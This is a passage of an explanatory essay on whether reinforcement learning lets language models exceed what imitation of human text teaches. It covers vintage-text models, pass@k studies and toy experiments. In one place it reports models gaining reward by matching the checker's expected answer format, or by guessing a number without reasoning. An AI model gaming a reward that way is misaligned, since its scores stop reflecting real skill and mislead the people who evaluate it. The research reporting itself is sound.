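A more direct test of the ceiling is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it can work out what people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in February 2026 that developers use a cutoff of 1911 and see whether the model arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes the proposal and several early attempts at similar tests.

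The model's success would count against the imitation ceiling only if it involved no reinforcement learning. It would then show that imitation can go beyond the human record as it stood in 1911, but not beyond what people could find with more time, since Einstein needed only four more years to complete general relativity.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Researchers therefore have to train new models from scratch.

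Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave the model the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without seeming to understand how the observations fitted together.

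Hla's models also weren't all pure imitators. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that Hla trained by reinforcement learning to reason about observations that contradict 19th-century physics. Success by that version would be hard to interpret, because a reward designed by someone who knows modern physics can steer a model towards the answer.

The largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested whether models trained on this kind of text could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. One model, given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along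 the alphabet, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understood the idea of an inverse, and report that the models improve slowly but steadily as they get larger.

Old text is hard to date because library scans can have the wrong year attached or contain a modern introduction. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If Talkie did produce a later discovery, the researchers would first have to rule out that its training text described that discovery.

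Such models are also too weak for their failures to mean much. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model called TypewriterLM and compares it with others on school science questions. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
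| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Some of the questions involve words and ideas newer than the models' training text, which makes the older models look worse than they are. Even so, nobody would expect a model that does no better than guessing on harder school science to discover relativity.

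Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects larger language models would fail too. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy argues that they can find patterns in data and could probably derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but couldn't come up with the assumptions. Einstein had very few observations to generalize from, and assumptions can't be deduced because deduction starts from them. Zahavy thinks coming up with them requires a model of the physical world grounded in something like sensory experience. The argument rests on one case, and it doesn't rule out that a language model could learn to come up with such assumptions from the many accounts people have left of doing so.

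A small experiment offers some support for the view that a model can predict well without finding the underlying theory. 张 recounts that Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. Yudkowsky's argument that perfect prediction would require finding the real law still holds.

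Better versions of the dated-text test will need more old text and cleaner copies of it. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text, although much of the physics and mathematics that Einstein used was in German. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model's training data described relativity many times, and it still couldn't do original physics, so a vintage model of the same quality would probably fail Hassabis's test whether or not imitation has a ceiling.

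## Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the base model can do

The leading models no longer learn by imitation alone, so the ceiling also depends on the argument's third premise, that later training only brings out what imitation taught. The best-known evidence for it is the April 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which Byrnes cites when he plays down the role of RL. Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and let both versions try each problem many times.

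### One attempt or a thousand

Most of the mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Another team had trained RL versions directly from these base models, rewarding only correct answers. The six tests ranged from school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students. Yue and colleagues also compared models that write programs and models that answer mathematical questions about images.

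For each problem they generated n answers, typically 128, 256 or 1,024, and counted the c correct ones. They then estimated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct one.

With one attempt per problem, the RL models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test of undergraduate-level problems in mathematics and science, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its RL version did. Programming tests showed the same pattern. The smallest Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also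 solved.

A hypothetical example shows why crossing curves suggest elicitation. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 2% of attempts and problem B on 1%. RL raises A to 60% and lowers B to zero, because the habits that help with A replace the ones needed for B. Average success on the first try rises from 1.5% to 30%. With 256 tries, however, the base model solves about 96% of such problems and the RL model only half. If RL had instead taught the model to solve problems that the base model never could, the RL model should still lead at large k. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, by Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), uses the same reasoning to distinguish broader ability from "sharpening", the concentration of probability on answers the model already gave. They add that pass@k cannot establish whether a model has found a strategy outside the base model's range.

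Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school word problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The RL model had also solved 25, 23 of them with sound reasoning at least once. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model used sound reasoning in five of its six clear cases and the RL model in four of its six. Luck therefore explains little of the base models' success.

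The paper also measures the base model's perplexity on the RL model's answers, which is lower when the base model is more likely to produce them. The RL model's answers fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model could easily have written them. But this test used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, which is far too few to support the paper's broader conclusion that all the RL model's reasoning already exists in the base model.

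By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed well above its base model at every value of k. This result serves as a control, showing that pass@k can detect a new ability when a model gains one. But DeepSeek had trained the teacher by RL, which leaves open whether RL gave the teacher new abilities or brought out those its own base model already had.

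The evidence that RL narrows what a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that RL fails to widen it. Yue and colleagues ran the training themselves, using 2,000 problems and six RL algorithms, and the base and RL models nearly tied at k = 256. On new problems of the same kind, the base model solved 69.1% and the RL models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. The base model was clearly ahead only after longer RL training.

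| Steps of RL | Solved on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

### What the first-try gain consists of

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) breaks down the gain from RL on a model's first answer, which is the one users mostly see. It compares 20 released RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to the models they started from. Those starting models had already learned to reason at length, mostly through distillation, so they are base models only in the looser sense. Each model attempted each physics and mathematics problem eight times under a token limit, and unfinished attempts scored zero.

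Yang divides the change in first-try success into three parts that add up exactly:

- Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the tokens run out.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often among finished answers.
- Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished all eight times and always got wrong. Because eight failures can be bad luck, Yang subtracts the starting model's score on problems that the RL model failed in the same way.

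At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the gain from RL came from finishing more answers within the limit. Much of that gain disappears if the starting model gets more tokens. On problems where RL had helped at 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems where RL had helped at 8,000 tokens, giving the starting models more tokens closed most, but not all, of the gap.

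A fairer comparison uses the token limit under which each RL model trained. With that limit, the average gain on physics was 1.7 percentage points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach never added more than 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets.

Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved and found that just five showed real differences in physics. In the main batch of 121, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. For most of the others, either the RL model was no longer the only one to solve the problem when both models answered again, or the two models' answers differed only in form.

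The gains in reliability also seem to come from steps the starting model could already produce. For problems that the starting model sometimes solved but the RL model solved more often, an AI reader picked out the step that made the difference. All 26 steps appeared in the starting model's attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model stated the step in its wrong attempts but failed to carry it through.

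However, Yang's definition of reach is strict. If the starting model never solves a problem but leaves even one of its eight attempts unfinished, the RL model's success on that problem counts towards finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain for models whose starting versions nearly always finished, and about a third for the rest. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of those the RL models got right. Counting them as new would raise the reach of one model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points.

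ProRL v2 trained for 3,000 steps and accounts for two of the five confirmed physics wins. Two other models, whose developers had added hints or partial solutions to the training problems, had the most reach on a harder physics set, and reading confirmed 13 of their 19 repeated wins there. So RL may extend a model's abilities more when training runs for a long time or includes help with hard problems. The evidence for longer training is mixed, though, because training length did not predict reach across the 16 models for which Yang knew it.

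### Getting the gain without the training

If RL only brings out what is there, some other method should be able to bring it out too. Karan and Du (2025) proposed one that needs no training and no reward, only a different way of sampling from the base model. If the model gives a whole answer x the probability p(x), they aim to pick it with a probability proportional to

p(x)^α

with α = 4 in the usual setting. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose one opening has a probability of 60% but leads to ten equally likely answers, each at 6%, and another has 40% but leads to only two, each at 20%. An equivalent temperature setting would choose the first opening 84% of the time. The power method would choose the second 96% of the time, because it favours answers that are likely as a whole.

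Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible answer, so Karan and Du's program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the more probable version. They reported results close to RL's on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. But when Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, it recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain on MATH-500. On the harder AIME problems it gave no consistent gain, and it left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition.

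Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation for the gains from power sampling. They found that power samplers don't get close to the intended probabilities with a realistic amount of computation. Much simpler methods, which generate several answers and keep the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, did about as well. On MATH-500, a Qwen2.5 base model scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 70.6% with a later version of the power method, and 70.0% with a simple rule that kept the most probable partial answers and continued from them. When Talwar and colleagues trained that model to match the intended probabilities closely, its answers became far too short.

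This criticism undermines the theory behind power sampling more than the case for elicitation. Lowering the temperature alone raised the same base model's score from 39.0% to 63.1%, so the model could do a good deal more than ordinary sampling showed. But on hard problems, nobody has yet recovered most of RL's gain by sampling from the base model alone.

Experiments with poor rewards also suggest that RL partly draws on existing abilities. Talwar and colleagues describe *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, in which models got better at mathematics even when the reward had little connection with correctness or tended to favour wrong answers. Such a reward can teach little mathematics, but training may make a model present its answer in the form that the checking program accepts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026)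 found that base models scored higher on every test when the program accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response. These results show that a higher score need not mean a new skill, though they don't rule out that an accurate reward can teach one.

Another possibility is that RL teaches a model when to use skills it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025) reaches this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a small Qwen3 model fit it fairly well. RL had raised the model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but substituted the RL model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model usually did,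 raised its score to 13.2%.

The RL model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, typically before checking its work. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed cues, its score fell to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on writing it in the right places. Still, 4% of tokens can matter a lot, because each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards. A grandmaster who took over one move in 25 could turn many of a weaker player's lost chess games into wins, but that wouldn't show that the weaker player had known how to win them.

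### Learning new problems while forgetting others

Pass@k is an average over many problems, so it can fall even while a model learns to solve some that it couldn't solve before. Chen and colleagues argue that the usual way of training makes this likely. Developers often sample eight answers to each training problem. If just one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

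More training on that problem can't improve this measure, but it still concentrates the model on the answers it already favours, at the expense of rarer ones. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. In their run with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, average first-try success on two hard tests barely changed between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, going from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

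They also tracked individual problems. The base model failed 265 of 976 test problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. By the end of training it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, so the average fell.

Many of those gains could be luck. If a problem's true success rate had not changed, a single correct answer would be as likely to appear before training as after it, and five correct answers would all appear after it only about 3% of the time. Only three of the 70 early gains had five or more correct answers, as did three of the 38 that remained at the end. By the same standard, 32 of the 152 losses are hard to explain by luck. The evidence that RL made the model lose solutions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that RL helped it find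 new ones.

Chen and colleagues then trained a version only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. On the harder tests, it beat the base model when both had 256 tries. A different choice of training problems removed the fall in the curve, so that fall is weaker evidence of a limit on RL. But with no correct answers to reward, this training can only make wrong answers less likely. The probability it takes from them has to go to other things the base model might have written, which is still close to elicitation.

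### Small models and larger ones

All these models are open and fairly small, and some of the RL runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Leading developers use far more RL, and some controlled studies find that RL adds abilities. Mathematics and programming are also common in pretraining data, so a base model may already have learned most of the methods needed for tests in these subjects.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to somewhat larger models and to tasks that require a series of actions with software tools. It covered 14 pairs of base and post-trained models, with up to 35 billion weights. The researchers expected post-training to matter more on these tasks, because such sequences are rare in pretraining text. Yet the base models often overtook their post-trained versions within 128 attempts. In a simulated online shop, the 31-billion-weight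 Gemma 4 base model completed more than 85% of tasks at least once, while the post-trained version completed 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model always completed from zero to 26%, but it also raised the share it never completed from 12% to 44%.

Among the Gemma models, larger base models needed fewer attempts to overtake their post-trained versions. In the online shop, the smallest needed more than 128 attempts and the largest about three. This counts against the idea that only small models show the effect. The comparison was not quite even, because the base models ran with helper software that made tool use easier, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the post-trained models. Post-training also included methods other than RL, so we can't tell from the study how much of the narrowing RL caused.

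### When a rare solution counts as an ability

Whether a base model counts as able to solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. If it finds the solution once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts will include a success less than 1% of the time, 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yang's test would usually miss this ability, while Yue and colleagues' largest test would usually detect it. Because Yang's test uses few attempts, RL can more easily appear to add something, so the small figure for reach is stronger evidence that RL mostly brings out what the base model can already do.

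The practical value of a rare correct answer depends on whether someone can recognise it. A developer with a verifier can run the base model 1,000 times and keep the one answer that is correct. If there is no verifier, one correct answer among 999 wrong ones is of little use, and training that raises the success rate to one half is an important improvement, even if the base model could already produce the solution occasionally.

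The limit found in these studies is also the base model's ability, not human ability. Every test problem had a known answer, and most were at school or undergraduate level. If RL only brings out abilities the base model already has, how far a model can go still depends on how much ability it gained in pretraining, which is the subject of the second premise.

Bringing out an existing ability is harder to distinguish from adding a new one when tasks are long. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the whole proof about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allowed 1,024 tries, and the proof would be counted as beyond it. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will complete the proof more than a third of the time. It would then produce proofs that nobody had seen the base model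 finish, even though RL had taught it no new steps.

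## Evidence that reinforcement learning can build what the base model lacks

It is hard to tell whether RL taught an ordinary language model a new method, because nobody knows everything in its pretraining text. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves, so that they know exactly what the models saw before RL began. In some of these experiments, RL has produced methods that were not in the pretraining data.

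### Shortcuts that the training data never showed

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on a game of rewriting strings of letters. Each rule pairs a letter with a longer string, such as "c" with "ae" and "a" with "bc". A step either expands a letter into its string or contracts a string into its letter. The researchers pretrained the model on random chains of these steps. In the RL stage, they gave it a long string and rewarded it for reducing the string to the right letter, without checking whether the intermediate steps obeyed the rules.

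A limit of 256 tokens per answer made the problems harder. At the easiest of five levels, a solution that uses only single steps fits within the limit. Each higher level needs one more single step than the level below, so the model has to find a shorter route to fit.

With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved ten of the 16 problems at the easiest level, three at the second level, one at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth. The RL model solved problems at both the fourth and fifth levels within 16 attempts, although its RL training had covered only the first three. The base model failed all 32,768 of its attempts at the two hardest levels, so its average chance of success per attempt there was probably below 1 in 10,000.

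Because the researchers knew every rule, they could classify every step the model wrote. At first, RL mainly made the model better at single contractions. After about 5,000 rounds of training, it increasingly wrote "macro" steps, which combine several successive contractions. For example, it could turn "bae" straight into "a" without writing the intermediate "bc". By about round 12,500, macro steps outnumbered single ones. "Parallel" steps, which make unrelated contractions at the same time, became common later still. By the end of training, most macro steps were shortcuts the model had found earlier in training.

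For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model only on its own successful attempts, by next-token prediction. This copy improved faster at first but levelled off, while the RL model kept improving. The copy also tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules.

RL did better because it also learns from failures. Suppose that a group of G attempts at one problem contains n successes, and that a certain kind of step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. The RL algorithm makes that step more common if the following difference is positive, and less common if it is negative:

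k₊ / n − k₋ / (G − n)

In a group with two successes and two failures, an illegal step that appears in one success and both failures gets a net weight of 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so RL discourages it. Training on successes alone teaches the model to copy the illegal step.

The success of RL also depended on pretraining. When a model's pretraining chains seldom had several contractions in a row, RL did not reliably find the shortcuts. Showing such models more contractions made little difference if the contractions were still mostly isolated.

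The token limit complicates the comparison with the base model. With more tokens, the base model might have solved the same problems one step at a time, and Yang would then count much of RL's gain as finishing within the limit. But the RL model finished by writing a kind of step absent from its pretraining data, so RL did more than make it write the old steps more directly.

### The same test on a pretrained language model

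Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on a new task: simplifying logic circuits within 128 tokens. The model might already have known how to do this, so they replaced the names of the logic gates with arbitrary symbols. They used fine-tuning to teach it what the symbols meant and how to remove one gate at a time, then applied RL.

Before RL, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that it could simplify gate by gate within the limit. On the four harder levels it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of those levels within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut.

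The researchers changed the variable names in every problem, so the model had not just memorised strings. It also applied one shortcut that RL had never required, replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, in seven of the nine circuits where this was possible. ("Y xor Y" is always false, so it adds nothing.) This shortcut was similar to two that the model had needed in training. The model had 11 chances to use a less similar one, replacing "(X and Y) or X" with X, and never did. The new skill therefore extended somewhat beyond the training problems, but only to a shortcut much like those it had learned.

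### How many successes RL needs to see

A model first writes a useful shortcut by chance. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often this has to happen before RL picks up the new action. They trained small models on 9 million simple text games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. In a few games, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. A failed key could therefore mean bad luck or a changed lock. If 5% of locks have changed, two failures raise the probability of a changed lock to 57%, so a good player should switch tools.

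The researchers varied how often the pretraining games showed a player switching after two failures. When players switched in one of 23 such decisions, nine of ten RL runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When players switched in one of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. RL even reduced the base model's small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because using the key usually earned the reward.

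The model learned to switch tools for all nine pairs of obstacles and tools in the test in 53 of 210 runs, for none in 138, and for some but not all in only 19. In one successful run, the model had never tried the other tool on a particular obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching at that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points.

The best predictor of success was the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same reward, and the algorithm has nothing to compare. As with pass@k, the probability that a group of N attempts contains at least one such success is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the chance that a single attempt switches and wins. Adding this probability up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups.

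A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch when the expected number of successful groups was about 10, a 50% chance when it was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80.

If a skill works once in 10,000 attempts and the attempts are made in groups of 16, about one group in 625 will contain a success. A run would need about 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts, to expect 35 successful groups.

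The number of attempts alone predicts the results less well, because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch when the attempts were split into groups of four, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. When the researchers showed the model the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned to switch.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then returned to the games in which players had switched only once in 232 decisions, and used four or eight times as much RL. Players learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs, almost exactly the number predicted from the count. More attempts were enough for RL to teach a skill that had seemed out of its reach.

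The figure of 35 comes from this toy world and one training recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled the number of groups required, and a strong penalty for diverging from the base model raised it by about half. Model size made no detectable difference, but the largest model had only 85 million weights. The experiments also covered only one family of RL algorithms, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much RL a commercial model would need.

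### Combining skills the model already has

A model may be unable to complete a long calculation even when it can easily find each step. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL on single steps is enough to overcome this. They made up calculations that the models were unlikely to have seen. In one, the model adds two three-letter codes letter by letter, using each letter's position in the alphabet (A = 0), so "A, C, Z" and "B, B, C" give "B, D, B". They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by RL on problems with one operation and tested them on problems with two to five.

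Before RL, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. RL raised the success rate on 22.6% of these problems to at least one in eight, averaging 60%. The paper explains the jump by the same multiplication as in the 100-step proof example. Raising the success rate of each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing all five from about 0.24% to about 17%.

Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time, so in the largest test by Yue and colleagues, the base model would usually count as having the same ability. The two sides disagree more about what to call the change than about what RL did. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single steps they had previously done well, much as RL models in other studies lost solutions.

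*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found something similar in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After RL, a model could handle puzzles with more numbers than those it had trained on and could build expressions with unfamiliar structures. It learned balanced expressions before deeply nested ones, and it stayed unreliable when most of the nesting was on the right.

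In other experiments, having the separate skills was not enough for RL to teach a model to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five calculations brought large improvements when earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples, but none when fine-tuning had covered only the individual calculations. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it already had. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which borrows its string-editing tasks from Yuan and colleagues, likewise reports that RL after fine-tuning substantially improved performance on new combinations.

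A few examples that combine skills can make a large difference. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested a model on applying four string operations in a row. Training on combined examples brought its accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%. With RL but no such training, accuracy stayed below 3%, even with twice as many training tokens. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found, for tasks on data structures, that practicing skills separately was not enough and that RL on combined tasks worked better.

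The clearest negative result comes from *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems. RL often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that combined two of those skills. Accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that required a different strategy from the one the model had practised.

A likely reason for the mixed results is that the models differed in how often they combined skills correctly before RL. Wang and colleagues' problems specify the operations and their order, so a pretrained model only has to carry them out. In OMEGA, the model also has to work out which skills a problem needs and how they fit together. If it almost never succeeds, RL has little to reward.

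### Longer training and help with the hardest problems

Two obvious remedies are to train for longer and to give the model some help. The best-known example of longer training is ProRL (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, ProRL found that prolonged RL let the model solve some problems that the base model had not solved despite extensive sampling. The method trains for more steps on a wide variety of tasks and periodically resets the reference model used in the penalty for drift.

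Later evidence on this recipe is mixed. ProRL v2, a successor, supplied two of the few new physics solutions that Yang confirmed, but its whole average gain in physics at the token limit used in its training came from finishing more answers. The guide *What Broke & Why* describes a team that cancelled a long RL run after a shorter one. In 64 attempts each, the team's base model had solved 20 of 30 problems and its RL model 19, including none of the ten that the base model had missed. The guide notes that this tested a standard recipe and leaves ProRL's claim open.

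Giving models help with hard problems has produced larger gains. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to about 20 of these, then used RL on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the process three times, measuring the model's performance on the problems again each time.

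Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this raised the average success rate within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed to solve 538 test problems, counting each model separately, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The published totals imply that the trained models also failed on about 38 problems that the starting models had solved. If training had changed nothing, the gains and losses would have been about equal by chance, so most of the gain must be real.

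The nature of the gain is less certain. One of the five, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, initially solved only 15% of MATH-500 problems on the first try. On the same test, the smaller reasoning models in Yang's study got 85% to 91% of their finished answers right. Many of the distilled model's answers may therefore have hit the token limit before finishing. If so, part of its improvement could come from shorter answers. Training on the teacher's solutions is also a form of distillation, which can add new abilities without RL. Cai and colleagues show that a little imitation and a lot of RL can work well together, but not that RL alone would have solved the new problems.

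### Why both sets of results can be true

The studies that found mostly elicitation and the studies that found new abilities are consistent, given differences in the chance of success at the start of training. In the earlier example, a skill works once in 10,000 attempts. A base model given 1,024 attempts would fail every time about 90% of the time, so a pass@1,024 test would usually count the skill as one the model lacks. An RL run with 22,000 groups could still have even odds of learning it, if the count from the toy world applied. A run of a few hundred groups almost certainly would not learn it, and would strengthen the model's existing habits instead.

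RL can also teach a model to solve hard problems by first rewarding it on easier ones. In the rewriting game, the model earned its first rewards on problems it could already solve, found shortcuts, and used them at levels where the base model had never succeeded. It did not need to solve the hardest problems during training. The elicitation studies mostly used mathematics and programming, which probably left less room for this kind of discovery.

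Even reachable successes are not always enough. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a simplified model that has to choose the right skill at each step and gets a reward only for the final answer. What matters is the ratio

P(success | the model chooses this skill) / P(success | it chooses another)

RL makes a skill more common at a given step if the ratio of the success rate with the skill to the success rate with the alternatives is above 1, and less common if it is below 1. Suppose the right first step leads to success 4% of the time and the alternatives 1% of the time. The ratio is 4, and RL teaches the model the right step. But if the model is so bad at the second step that the right first step succeeds only 0.5% of the time, while a crude guess succeeds 1% of the time, the ratio is 0.5 and RL teaches the model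 to guess. Barzilai and colleagues prove that when each right step gives a clear advantage, the number of training rounds grows only with the square of the number of steps. Without that advantage, learning can take exponentially long or settle on a worse method.

In practice, reinforcement learning does reward guesses. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a model answered a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning, and received full reward because the number was right. The model learned most from problems it solved some of the time. Training on one very hard problem at a time sometimes helped, but often made the model worse.

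The gains from RL can also stop early. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), ordinary RL on finding small details in large images raised accuracy on hard cases from 42.5% to 53.8% within ten steps, but accuracy was 50.0% after 200 steps. The authors attribute the plateau to the many attempts that earned no reward. More varied training problems may help by giving a model more chances to succeed. In the artificial problem-solving task of *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025), RL mostly made the model more reliable. But where RL had begun to widen the range of problems the model could solve, a larger and more varied set of training problems widened it much further.

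So premise 3 of the argument for a ceiling, that later training only brings out what imitation taught, is too strong as a general rule. RL can combine known parts into methods that the model did not have in usable form. In these experiments, the parts themselves came from pretraining or fine-tuning. The resulting methods could still exceed human level, because people have not tried every combination of the steps they know.

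### How much RL the leading developers use

Whether these combinations stay small depends largely on the scale of training, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear not to have disclosed how much computing power they use for RL. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis described the amount at the big labs as generally small compared with pretraining. It has since grown, though the best public evidence still comes from a smaller company, Cursor, which reported using more computing power to post-train Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain it.

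A company's total computing budget is a poor guide to how much RL its released models received. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that final training runs account for only a small share of the computing that OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax use for research and development. Much of the rest goes to experiments.

A leading developer can run far more attempts than the academic studies did, and can choose problems on which its model sometimes succeeds. Its base model also has more skills to combine and probably gets each step right more often. Because a long solution requires every step to be right, even a modest improvement in each step greatly increases the number of complete solutions that RL can reward. Studies of small models may therefore underestimate what RL adds at the largest scale.

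Toy games could also make RL look easier than it is. A game takes only a few dozen tokens, and a program scores it without error. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that one attempt at a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half might use more than a million output tokens and might receive only a pass or a fail at the end. At that length, the 350,000 attempts in the worked example would use more than 350 billion tokens. A strong base model may also have learned many useful combinations from its training text, which would leave fewer for RL to build.

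Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to test their count on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The model could make sensible individual decisions, but it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave replies that were not valid moves. They could not run RL on it, so the count remains untested on a pretrained language model.

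## How far longer reasoning and search carry a model

A model can also do better without further training by spending more computation on each question. Even defenders of the ceiling list this inference-time search among the ways around it. How much it helps depends mostly on whether there is a way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

### Ways to spend the computation

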